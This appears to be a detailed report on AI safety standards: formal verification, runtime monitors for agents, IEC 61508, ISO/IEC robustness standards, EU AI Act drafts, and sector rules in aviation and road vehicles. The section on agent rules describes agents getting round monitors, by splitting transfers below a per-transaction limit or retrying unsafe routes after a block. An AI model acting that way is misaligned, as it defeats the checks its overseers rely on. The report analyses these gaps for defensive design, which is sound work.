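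An experiment by Anthropic shows how much stating a property can help in finding bugs, even without a formal proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of programs containing 21 known logic bugs, each of which broke a rule the program was supposed to follow. When Claude tried to argue informally that the code was correct, it found 8 of the bugs if it had to infer the rule from the code and all 21 if the researchers supplied the rule. In ordinary code review, supplying the rule raised the number from 11 to 20.

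By giving Claude the rule, the researchers also told it roughly where to look, because they already knew the program broke that rule. A developer who writes rules before knowing of any bugs would probably see a smaller improvement. Still, the results suggest finding the right rule can be harder for AI than checking whether a program follows it.

Metz makes the same point in *Cyber Defence* about companies that hope to verify the world's software with AI: somebody must first specify how each program should behave. Even then, programs can behave in ways their designers did not foresee. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* distinguishes four things that may not match: the properties people want, the specification, the program and the real world. AI can now do much of the work of proving that a program meets its specification, but such a proof does not show that the specification captures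 what people want.

Programmers usually have a reason for each step in a program, such as keeping a counter below the length of a list, and a proof can follow those reasons. Training leaves no such reasons in a network's weights, so a proof may have to examine an enormous number of combinations of on and off nodes. Writing proofs faster doesn't reduce that number, but an AI system could help by finding an explanation of the network that allows a shorter proof, as Gross and colleagues did by hand for models that pick the largest number. So far, the large AI-written proofs are about mathematics and ordinary software.

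### Formal rules for agents

Language-model agents use tools to send messages, move money or change files, and these actions are much easier to specify than the text of a conversation. Suppose a bank's agent must log a customer in before reading the account. In temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, the rule is:

(not read) W login

W means "unless and until", so the rule is that no read happens before a login. A monitor can enforce it by recording whether a login has happened and blocking read requests until one has. If every read has to go through the monitor, the rule holds for any sequence of actions the language model attempts.

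The difficult part is often writing the rule. "Login eventually happens" is also a valid formula and might look right, but it allows the agent to read the account before logging in. A monitor with a perfect proof would then enforce the wrong rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing agent safety, and identified specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

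Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65 per cent. However, existing guarantees cover only single actions or short sequences, and a series of permitted actions can still do harm. If a monitor allows any transfer below £10,000, an agent can make ten transfers of £9,000 each. A rule limiting the running total would prevent this, but someone has to think of adding it.

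Blocking unsafe actions also does not ensure that the agent completes its task safely. In a study of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both correctly and safely. After a block, the agents tried another route, which was often unsafe too. Each new attempt also gives an agent another chance to get past the monitor.

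These figures could change considerably. Dantas and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, and each of those seven rests on only one or two studies in narrow settings. The result about transactions comes from a single study. Dantas and colleagues also found no method that is sound, complete and scalable and also preserves both the meaning of the rules and the agent's usefulness.

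A standard could sensibly require proof for the rules that a monitor can enforce completely, such as a limit on total spending, and separate tests of the agent's overall behaviour. The tests should report the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. The share of unsafe actions blocked would be misleading by itself, because a monitor that blocks everything would score 100 per cent.

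## How existing standards divide AI safety

Standards bodies already cover AI safety in separate documents, divided by method, legal requirement or industry. Several of these documents discuss proofs about neural networks or limits on their errors, but none requires a formal guarantee for a network. Much of the work on safety builds on IEC 61508, which dates from 1998 and assumes that engineers design each safety function themselves.

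### Failure rates in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as a circuit that stops a factory press when someone reaches into it. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on such systems working correctly. Engineers estimate how dangerous the equipment would be without the safety function, then choose one of four safety integrity levels (SILs) for it. For functions in frequent or continuous use, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour.

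| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Highest permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | one in about 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | one in about 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | one in about 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | one in about 11,400 years |

Engineers can calculate these rates for hardware because parts fail at random and manufacturers keep records of how often. Software doesn't wear out. A bug causes what IEC 61508 calls a systematic failure, which has a definite cause in the design and will recur until somebody changes it. For software, the standard therefore lists development techniques for each level instead of requiring a measured failure rate. At SIL 4, it highly recommends formal proof.

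A network's mistakes are also systematic, but the software techniques are hard to apply because they rely on a written description of what each part of the program should do, and nobody has one for learned weights.

A developer could measure the network's failure rate instead, but the hourly limits are strict for a system that makes many decisions. A network that processes 30 camera images a second makes 108,000 decisions an hour. If every wrong decision were dangerous, SIL 3 would allow less than one error in a trillion images. By the 3/n rule, a tester would have to run the network on more than three trillion independent images without an error to support the claim that it meets this limit.

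IEC 61508 has another scale for functions needed no more than once a year. It suits networks better because it limits the probability of failure each time the function is needed. On this scale, SIL 3 requires a probability below 0.001, which 3,000 trials without a failure would support with 95 per cent confidence. However, 3,000 realistic examples of such a rare emergency would be hard to find.

### Functional safety for AI

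The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC address these problems in a joint technical report, TR 5469. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes three ways of using AI:

- inside a safety function
- to control equipment that a safety function without AI keeps safe
- as a tool for designing safety functions

The water tank with a backup controller is an example of AI-controlled equipment with a conventional safety function. The engineer can apply IEC 61508 to the backup and doesn't need to assess the network in the same way.

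If the network is part of the safety function, the method of assessing it depends on how well people understand the task. Where there is a known scientific relationship between the inputs and the output, the developer may be able to show that the model meets existing functional safety requirements. Where there isn't, TR 5469 describes a procedure for deriving acceptance criteria at three stages of building and running the system. The first verification problem it lists is the lack of a specification written in advance. Another is that a system that keeps learning in service will gradually stop behaving like the one the engineers tested.

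A technical report gives information and contains no requirements, so no product can conform to TR 5469. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2025) investigated the report in *No safe AI standardization in sight at present*, and the title states their conclusion. The lack of requirements supports that conclusion for TR 5469. Its successor, the TS 22440 series that ISO and IEC are preparing under the same title, could change the situation because a technical specification can contain requirements. A data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), still listed the series as under development in July.

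### A robustness standard in three parts

ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, is the closest precedent for dividing a standard by type of evidence. Its overview, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that describes existing methods. The part on formal methods, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a full international standard. The part on statistical methods is still a draft, and the ISO/IEC listing showed by mid-2026 that voting on it had closed. Publishing the parts separately allowed ISO/IEC to release the standard on formal methods before the one on statistical methods was finished.

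The formal-methods part defines four properties that a developer might want to prove:

- Stability means that the output stays the same when the input varies within a stated domain. Local robustness is one example.
- Sensitivity is how much the output varies when the input changes. The developer sets a limit and checks that the network stays within it.
- Relevance is the order of importance of the inputs. For a network that recognises vehicles, a developer might check that the most important pixels are on the wheels.
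- Reachability concerns a system that acts repeatedly in its environment. It asks whether the system can ever get into a particular state, such as a collision.

To claim stability, a developer must state the input domain, the range of outputs and the expected property. A developer can compare two networks only by testing them on the same task and domain, with the same objective. For reachability, the developer also needs a model of how each action changes the environment, which is the role of the world model in Guaranteed Safe AI.

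These rules prevent vague claims such as "robust to noise", but they do not set a minimum level of robustness. One developer could prove stability for changes of 1/255 to each pixel value and another for changes of 8/255, and both could cite the standard. The definitions also do not specify whether an inconclusive result counts as a failure.

The standard's account of scale is optimistic. It describes formal methods as applicable to all types of neural network, though it acknowledges that they can be hard to scale and identifies attention layers as the hardest part of a transformer to verify. But a method that applies to a network may still fail to prove anything useful about it. Three years after the standard, even the best verifier in the 2026 contest left more than a third of the transformer problems unsolved.

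The definitions are also worth checking before reuse, because the entry for sensitivity appears to contain a mistake. Sensitivity is defined as the extent to which the output varies, but a note to the definition describes a more sensitive network as *less* likely to change its output when a change to the input is informative.

Relevance is a form of interpretability, and it fits awkwardly into a standard about proof. ISO/IEC warn that experts may disagree about which results are acceptable, and suggest a vote as one way to settle this. A program may be able to prove which pixels matter most, but a vote that these are the right pixels is a judgement rather than a formal guarantee.

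### The draft on statistical methods

ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) uses the same four properties but also covers inputs outside the intended domain. For a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany, background noise is a difficult condition inside the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. Testing the system on Austrian speakers shows users what to expect, but does not establish that it is suitable for those speakers. The series therefore has no separate part for safe generalisation, most of which falls under statistical methods.

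In one type of test, the developer sets a permitted failure rate in advance, and the system counts as robust if its measured rate is lower. This criterion is much weaker than a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose the permitted rate is 0.1 per cent and the system passes all of 100 tests. Its measured rate is zero, so it meets the criterion, but the upper confidence limit on its true failure rate is about 3 per cent. If the rule used that limit instead of the measured rate, the developer would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. The draft requires test data that represents the domain, but representative data does not make up for a small number of tests.

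The draft also describes some sampling methods as unsound, in contrast to formal verification. This is correct for claims about every input. But a probabilistic guarantee is both statistical and formal, so it has no obvious place in a series that treats statistical and formal methods as alternatives.

The draft also requires developers who move a network to different hardware to account for changes in numerical precision and in the order of operations. Szász and colleagues used such changes to mislead verifiers. The draft recommends checking statistically that the deployed network still meets its thresholds, which is useful even for a developer who has a proof.

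The draft statistical part cites the formal-methods part as a normative reference, so anyone using it needs both. However, the two parts define some of the same terms differently. The formal-methods part defines stability as the extent to which the output stays the same, so a network can be more or less stable. The statistical part defines it as the ability to produce an unchanging output under specified disturbances. Two assessors working from the same series could therefore use "stable" in different senses.

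ISO and IEC deal with interpretability mainly in a separate document, TS 6254, which they published in 2025. According to Portail Qualité, it covers objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability.

### European standards for the AI Act

The EU divides its AI standards by the requirements of the AI Act rather than by type of evidence. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for standards in ten areas. The table shows the main document for each area, and "prEN" marks a draft.

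| Area | Document |
|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 |
| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 |

Neither formal methods nor interpretability has its own area. Proofs about networks would fit best under robustness, and proofs about the surrounding software under cybersecurity.

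EN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework", has five parts but was originally planned as two. An earlier data sheet from Portail Qualité lists one part on logging, transparency and human oversight and another on accuracy and robustness. The drafting committee later gave each subject its own part. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* now covers only accuracy, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project record from the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for the robustness part.

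The change has also made the numbering confusing. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists prEN 18229-2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but with an abstract about transparency. A developer who cites that number also needs to give the draft's date and title.

### Missed deadlines

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

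They responded with an exceptional measure to shorten the approval process. A draft normally goes through an enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, and then a formal vote on the revised text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can now skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive. In that case, the committee will deal with the comments in the next version, so the first published version may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

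The EU also postponed the rules themselves. Those for high-risk uses, such as in education, employment and law enforcement, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The separate robustness project has 16 months from its start to the first of these dates. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that a European standard takes six years on average and that the Commission wants to cut this to four. The robustness part can probably reuse earlier work on accuracy and robustness, but even four years would be too long to meet the 2027 date.

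Outsiders have had little chance to see how the drafts are changing. Confidentiality rules prevent the experts from revealing working drafts or current discussions (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2023). On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman announced that the ombudswoman had asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

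### What a developer gains by following a standard

So far, only EN 18286, the standard on quality management, is complete. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard to support the AI Act. The standard covers how a company defines, runs and maintains its quality management system. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published a decision in the Official Journal.

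An authority that doubts whether a company following the standard complies with the law now has to prove that the company doesn't. But the European Commission explains in its request to the standards organisations that this presumption of conformity covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses. EN 18286 can help a company show that it has a proper quality management system, but it creates no presumption that the company's product is robust.

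A finished standard may also leave gaps. Pouget and colleagues explain that a working group sometimes settles a dispute by removing the disputed material, even if the Commission asked for it. The presumption of conformity would then not cover that subject. Because the standards are voluntary, developers could still comply by interpreting the law themselves, but they would have to defend their interpretation.

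The robustness standard is unlikely to set a numerical limit that applies to every product. Pouget and colleagues contrast AI with food safety, where experts can use decades of experience to set a maximum lead content for each type of food. They expect AI standards to rely more on expert judgement because AI products are newer and far more diverse.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness has no meaning until somebody states which aspect of performance must stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand and where it will operate. The planned standards apply across all sectors and don't yet contain this detail, so the paper proposes adding it in several layers. For a medical scanner, for example, somebody has to decide how far the patient may move between images, which a general standard cannot specify.

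### Aviation and road vehicles

Standards for one industry can be more specific because the equipment and the dangers are better known. The AI Act allows for this. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), its high-risk rules apply directly to products such as toys and medical devices, but for cars, aircraft and trains the EU relies mainly on each sector's own laws for AI requirements.

In aviation, developers normally trace each requirement to the code that implements it, then test that code. They can't trace a requirement to a neural network's weights in the same way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed learning assurance, which requires evidence about the data, the training process and the finished model. Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data covers them.

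In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA also asks applicants for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model can perform in service than in development. This is the closest any standards body or regulator has come to asking for a formal guarantee about a network. A developer could meet the request with a compression bound or a held-out test, but the resulting bound would hold only if flights resemble the data. The paper is guidance, not a binding rule.

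EASA has also studied formal methods. In a 2023 project with Collins Aerospace, it considered a network that estimates a bearing's remaining life. Engineers would expect the estimate never to rise when the signs of wear increase, and a verifier can check this property. The example suggests why a sector standard can make better use of proofs than a general one. Engineers understand how bearings wear out, so they know what to prove.

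ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It is used alongside two older standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics, and ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate, as when a camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. Many of a neural network's mistakes are of the second kind.

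Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle and present a structured argument that the component meets them. A proof about the network can support this argument, as can tests, data analysis and safeguards elsewhere in the vehicle. This flexibility is useful because a mistake by the network need not cause an accident. If the network misses a pedestrian but radar independently detects them, the vehicle may still brake in time.

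### General-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, do not belong to any one sector. The European Parliament briefing reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for them. The briefing instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which it presents as a comparable tool. However, only harmonised standards can give a presumption of conformity.

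For the most capable models, the code builds on the safety frameworks that leading developers had already begun to publish. These frameworks typically list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and state which safeguards the developer will use once a model has those capabilities. Under functional safety standards, engineers start from the harm instead. They estimate its severity and probability, decide what risk is tolerable and derive a maximum failure rate for the safety function.

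The difference affects what a developer has to prove. Testers can give a probabilistic guarantee that a safeguard fails on fewer than one request in 100,000, provided they define failure and the source of the requests. The evidence that a model cannot help make a weapon depends on how hard the testers tried to get that help from it. Developers start from capabilities partly because nobody has the accident records needed to calculate the probability of such rare and severe harm.

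Developers who sign the code's safety chapter must write a framework with their own criteria for acceptable risk, then evaluate their models against it. They must also make somebody responsible for each part of the work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this commitment, which divides responsibility into four kinds: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

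These duties resemble good practice in other safety-critical industries, as the European Commission report notes, and they can make it harder for a company to ignore a known danger. But they apply to the company rather than the model, and a well-run company can still release an unsafe model. A developer could use a formal guarantee as evidence under the code, for example by proving that an agent cannot exceed a spending limit. The code does not require formal guarantees, so a developer can rely entirely on evaluations.

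## Whether to split the standard, and what each part would require

A drafter could put proved bounds, safe generalisation and interpretability into one safety-by-design standard, or write a sub-standard for each. The closest published proposal is *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, by a member of the European working group on risk management for general-purpose AI. It argues that policymakers should require models to be interpretable, boundable and corrigible. "Boundable" means the developer can guarantee a maximum failure probability or predictable limits on the failures. "Corrigible" means people can always shut the system down or change its objective. The paper includes no tests or pass marks, and concedes that its criteria may seem unrealistic for now.

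Aviation has a more practical precedent. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a two-year research project that treated data representativeness, generalisation guarantees and robustness as three separate technical subjects. The draft standard below draws on both precedents, but its clauses and numbers are illustrative, and no standards body has adopted them.

### Reasons to split

The three kinds of evidence differ in maturity. Verifiers can already prove or disprove useful properties of small networks, and ISO/IEC 24029 has a published part on formal methods. Interpretability is less mature. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reports that NIST listed it among the subjects that need more scientific work before standardisation. A single standard would have to be delayed until interpretability matures or include requirements for it that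 nobody can yet justify.

The parts also need different experts. Checking a proof takes knowledge of formal methods, while judging whether a set of photographs represents winter driving takes knowledge of roads. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors who lack some of the necessary skills could subcontract or form consortia. Separate sub-standards would make this easier, because an accreditation body could approve each firm only for the parts that firm understands.

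Finally, the methods change at different speeds. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, but Anthropic's interpretability team now plans 6 to 18 months ahead. A drafter could keep one document and mark its interpretability clauses as guidance, but each update to the guidance would then require revising a document that also contains binding rules.

### Reasons to keep one standard

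If the standard is split, a product could pass every part and still be unsafe. For example, a property of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks such as "never advise clear of conflict when an intruder is directly ahead" concerns one run of one network. Avoiding a collision takes many runs, and between runs both aircraft move and the software may switch networks.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this whole loop. They started from near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and worked backwards to see whether an ordinary encounter could lead to one. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder flying in a straight line, and still found real failures within a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the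 system turned it back into danger.

A single standard that covered only the networks would also miss this gap. Closing it requires a rule about the whole system. But splitting the standard makes the gap easier to overlook, because each committee can assume that another is dealing with the flight dynamics. Each sub-standard should therefore make developers list their assumptions, and an umbrella part should require evidence for each one.

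Splitting the standard could also let a developer prove one easy property, get a certificate and advertise the product as "safe by design". The drafter can reduce this risk by allowing certificates only under the umbrella part. Assessment under a sub-standard would instead produce a report that states the exact property and its limits. Some buyers won't read the report, but a developer could choose trivial properties under a single standard too, so who chooses the properties matters more than whether the standard is split.

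The most basic objection to splitting the standard is that safety is a property of the whole system. EASA (2026) says its themes for trustworthy AI are most useful when considered together, "rather than as separate checklists". Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the entire system. These are good reasons to have an umbrella part, but they don't rule out separate assessments that feed into it.

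The assessments affect each other, though, because training a network to be verifiable usually makes it less accurate. A developer could submit a verifiable version to one assessor and an accurate version to another. The umbrella part should require all the evidence to apply to the same weights, settings and hardware.

### A safety case as the umbrella

The umbrella part could require a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a documented, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The evidence can include formal proofs, tests and studies of a model's internal mechanisms.

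Suppose a network controls the speed of a warehouse robot. The developer claims that the robot fails to slow down for a person in at most one encounter in 10,000, and offers this evidence:

- A proof shows that the robot always slows down when its sensor readings are in a set D.
- Tests show that the readings fall outside D in at most 2 per cent of encounters.
- Further tests show that the robot fails in at most 0.5 per cent of the encounters outside D.

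The argument multiplies the two limits to get 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001. If each test result has 95 per cent confidence, both limits hold with at least 90 per cent confidence. The calculation also requires both tests to represent the warehouse where the robot will work.

Interpretability can help justify an assumption behind this calculation, though it doesn't supply any of the numbers. If everyone in the tests wore a reflective jacket, the network might have learned to detect jackets instead of people. An explanation of the network could reveal this before it has to detect a visitor without a jacket.

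A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), regulators in high-stakes industries often require positive evidence that a risk is below a threshold. Reactor designers, for example, must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. Under such a rule, an AI developer could not pass just because nobody had found a problem.

The type of evidence can change as methods improve. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a suggestion that safety cases for frontier AI use evaluations in the short term and could use mathematical models and formal proofs later.

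Lee and colleagues explain why safety cases are harder to write for AI than for conventional machines. Engineers usually start from a fixed design with known ways to fail, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. If a company builds on another firm's language model, that model may also change without notice.

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The umbrella part could apply this rule to each piece of evidence. If the robot's developer retrained the network, the proof and the failure rate would lapse. A proof about a separate emergency brake would remain valid if it made no assumptions about the network.

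A safety case can also be persuasive but wrong, especially when the developer writes it. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check it. The assessor should also choose some of the properties and tests, so the developer can't select only those the product will pass.

### Four ways to divide the standard

Dividing by kind of claim is only one option. The table compares it with three others.

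| Division | Parts | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Proved bounds, safe generalisation, interpretability | Each part needs one set of skills | Nobody may check the whole system |
| Strength of evidence | Qualitative, quantitative, formal | Riskier systems need stronger evidence | The strongest evidence may not exist for the riskiest systems |
| Layer | Network, system, infrastructure | Each company answers for what it builds | The same methods appear in every part |
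| Sector | Aviation, road vehicles, medicine and so on | Limits can be specific | General-purpose models have no sector |

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) divides its standard into levels that require increasingly strong evidence of safety. A system's level depends on its strength in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in one of these needs safety audits, including red-teaming. One strong in two needs an approved assessment that limits the risk of major harm. One strong in all three needs formal verification, including a proof that it will never resist being turned off.

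This rule matches the evidence required to the risk, but not to what developers can prove. The ACAS Xu networks are among the easiest to verify, but they would never need a proof because they are not general and so could be strong in two respects at most. A highly capable general-purpose agent would need a proof that nobody can currently produce. The institute expects that AI will be able to write verifiable programs that could replace such networks. Until then, the rule would in effect ban such agents. People who think these agents are too dangerous to release without proof may welcome a ban, but a legislature could impose one directly.

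Other proposals also use levels. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) bases its levels on expected harm and specifies in advance how developers must respond at each one. Brundage and colleagues instead define four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

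Dividing the standard by layer, into network, system and infrastructure parts, suits products with several suppliers. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model can prove that its own software enforces a spending limit, but it usually can't inspect or retrain the model. But the rules for proofs would have to be repeated in all three parts, and the versions could become inconsistent.

Aviation is combining a general standard with sector rules. In November 2025 EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the public comment period closed in March and that a second proposal will apply the specifications to individual areas of aviation. Sector experts can then set limits without redefining the basic terms.

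The draft below divides the standard by kind of claim, because the kind of claim determines which methods and skills an assessor needs. The other divisions are still useful, since each sub-standard can grade the strength of the evidence, the safety case can connect the layers, and sector bodies can set the numerical limits.

### The three sub-standards

| | Proved bounds | Safe generalisation | Interpretability |
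|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Networks and surrounding software with a written specification | The match between the inputs assessed and those met in use | Explanations and internal monitors |
| Required claim | Outputs stay in P for every input in D, or fail with probability at most p for a stated source | Failures stay below p in every listed condition, and a fallback handles other inputs | A named internal feature predicts or causes a named behaviour |
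| Acceptable evidence | A proof from a sound verifier, or enough independent trials | Held-out tests for each condition, plus tests of the detector and fallback | Interventions, with random changes for comparison, and tests on planted faults |
| Acceptance criterion | Every listed property proved, or an upper confidence limit below p | An upper confidence limit below p in every condition | Error rates within limits set before the test |
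| What the assessor reruns | The proof check, on the exact network | The tests, on a fresh sample | The intervention and fault tests, on new cases |
| Status | Binding for surrounding software and networks with few numerical inputs; otherwise guidance | Binding | Guidance, but binding on developers who rely on it |

Unlike ISO/IEC 24029, the draft gives probabilistic guarantees a clear place. The part on proved bounds covers limits on the failure rate for inputs from a stated source. The part on safe generalisation covers whether that source resembles actual use, and what happens when it doesn't.

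An "unknown" result from a verifier would not count as a proof. The developer could then shrink the input set, change the network, or offer a failure-rate limit if the sector's rules allow one. Some safe products would fail under this rule, but the developer is best placed to fix the problem.

The draft uses the number and type of inputs to decide when a developer must supply a proof, and a sector body would have to set the exact boundary. This duty should not depend on whether current verifiers succeed, because a developer could then escape it by rewriting the network to be harder to verify. It also should not depend on the number of parameters, which is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

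For safe generalisation, the drafter can adapt EASA's 2024 concept paper, which also asks applicants to check their generalisation bounds on test data. EASA acknowledges that bounds based on a model's complexity are often too large for neural networks, and points to bounds from a large separate test set as an interim solution. It also warns that changing a model after testing may make the test set unusable for the next version, so the draft has the assessor draw a fresh sample.

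The interpretability part makes explaining a network optional, but a developer who cites an explanation in the safety case must show that it passes the tests. This keeps immature methods from becoming compulsory and discourages developers from adding impressive but untested explanations.

### Two applicants

Suppose two developers apply under the draft, one with the ACAS Xu aircraft networks and the other with a general-purpose language model that can act as an agent.

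| Requirement | Aircraft networks | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Met | Met only for tool use and narrow policies |
| Proof for every input in D | Met for most listed properties | Met only for surrounding software |
| Limit on the failure rate | Possible for a stated mix of encounters | Possible for a stated source of prompts |
| Declared domain | Met, as numerical ranges | Partly met, as a list of uses |
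| Tests in every listed condition | Possible | Partial |
| Fallback outside the domain | Needs a separate system | Partly met, by refusing or asking a person |
| Tested explanation | Not needed | Partial, for specific monitors |
| Safety case for the whole system | Not met for the full speed range | Possible only for a limited use |

### The aircraft networks

The assessor could check the proofs quickly, since a full rerun takes at most six hours under the time limits that Ladner and colleagues set for the contest. A verifier can also produce a record for the assessor to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses the ACAS Xu networks to test ways of shortening the proofs that the verifier Marabou produces.

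Some of the listed properties are false. Property 2, about distant and much slower intruders, fails on 35 networks. The applicant can argue that this behaviour is acceptable and withdraw the property. The assessor would have to agree, and the final report should mention the withdrawal, because otherwise developers could quietly drop every property that fails.

The applicant could also try to bound the probability of a violation. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) presents a method that calculates upper and lower bounds on this probability, and tests the method on the same networks. The method stops examining regions below a set size, so a gap remains between the two bounds.

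A proof about the trained network might not apply after the network is converted to run on the flight computer. In its concept paper, EASA asks applicants to show that this conversion has not harmed the model's required properties, and it expects them to need special techniques, such as formal methods, to do so.

The declared domain is unusually clear. The aircraft's own speed must be between 100 and 1,200 feet per second, for example, and a few lines of code can reject any other value. However, the ranges do not cover everything that matters, because an intruder can turn suddenly while every reading stays within its range.

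The application fails at the safety case. The collisions Bak and Tran found occurred inside the declared domain, so the applicant cannot claim that the system prevents collisions throughout that domain. The product might have passed if it had only needed to meet the sub-standards.

The applicant could try to narrow the claim. Bak and Tran proved that a modified system is safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of cases to check. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. The method works for networks of any size because the program only has to run them, but the number of cases grows rapidly with the number of inputs.

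This proof would be of little commercial use. Those speeds are about 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres an hour, roughly the speed of sound. At 964 feet per second, the original system could still cause a near collision. The proof also applies only to the version that rounds its inputs and checks for collisions once a second, and it still assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight.

Simulation would have revealed some of these failures but could easily have missed others. When Bak and Tran simulated random encounters with both aircraft at the same height, they found an average of about 17 unsafe ones in every 1.5 million. In 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters where the aircraft started at different heights, they found an average of only 0.07 unsafe encounters per batch, so at least 93 batches contained none.

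Interpretability is optional for this applicant, but it could help repair the system. In one failure, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment, the intruder's direction passed from −π to π, two numbers that both mean "directly behind". Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. An engineer could test this by giving a network each value in turn and keeping the other inputs the same. Different advice would show that the network responds to the same physical situation in two ways.

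### The language model

The language-model developer cannot prove that the whole model causes no harm, because it has no specification for "causes no harm". It can still prove limits on what the agent does. If every payment goes through a small verified program, the agent cannot exceed its spending limit, whatever the model outputs. A similar approach would work for some forms of corrigibility. For example, the developer could prove that a stop command always cuts off the model's access to its tools, without knowing the model's goals.

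For ordinary conversation, the developer can offer an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a separate model, the safety judge, checks the answers to 300,000 independent prompts from a stated source and marks none as breaking the written policy. The rate of marked violations for that source is then below one in 100,000 with 95 per cent confidence. If the judge detects only half of all violations, the limit on the true rate is one in 50,000. Neither limit applies when an attacker searches for prompts that cause violations.

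Safe generalisation is harder to show because the domain is so broad. With 50 languages and 20 types of task, there are 1,000 combinations. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent in each combination would take about three million trials in total, even if the model never failed. Users will also invent tasks outside those 20 types.

General-purpose models fit conventional certification poorly. EASA, for example, requires an applicant who reuses an existing model to identify the functions that the product does not need and prepare to deactivate them. This may be practical for an image classifier with a few surplus categories, but nobody can list all the unused abilities of a language model or switch them all off. EASA also does not currently accept systems that continue learning in service.

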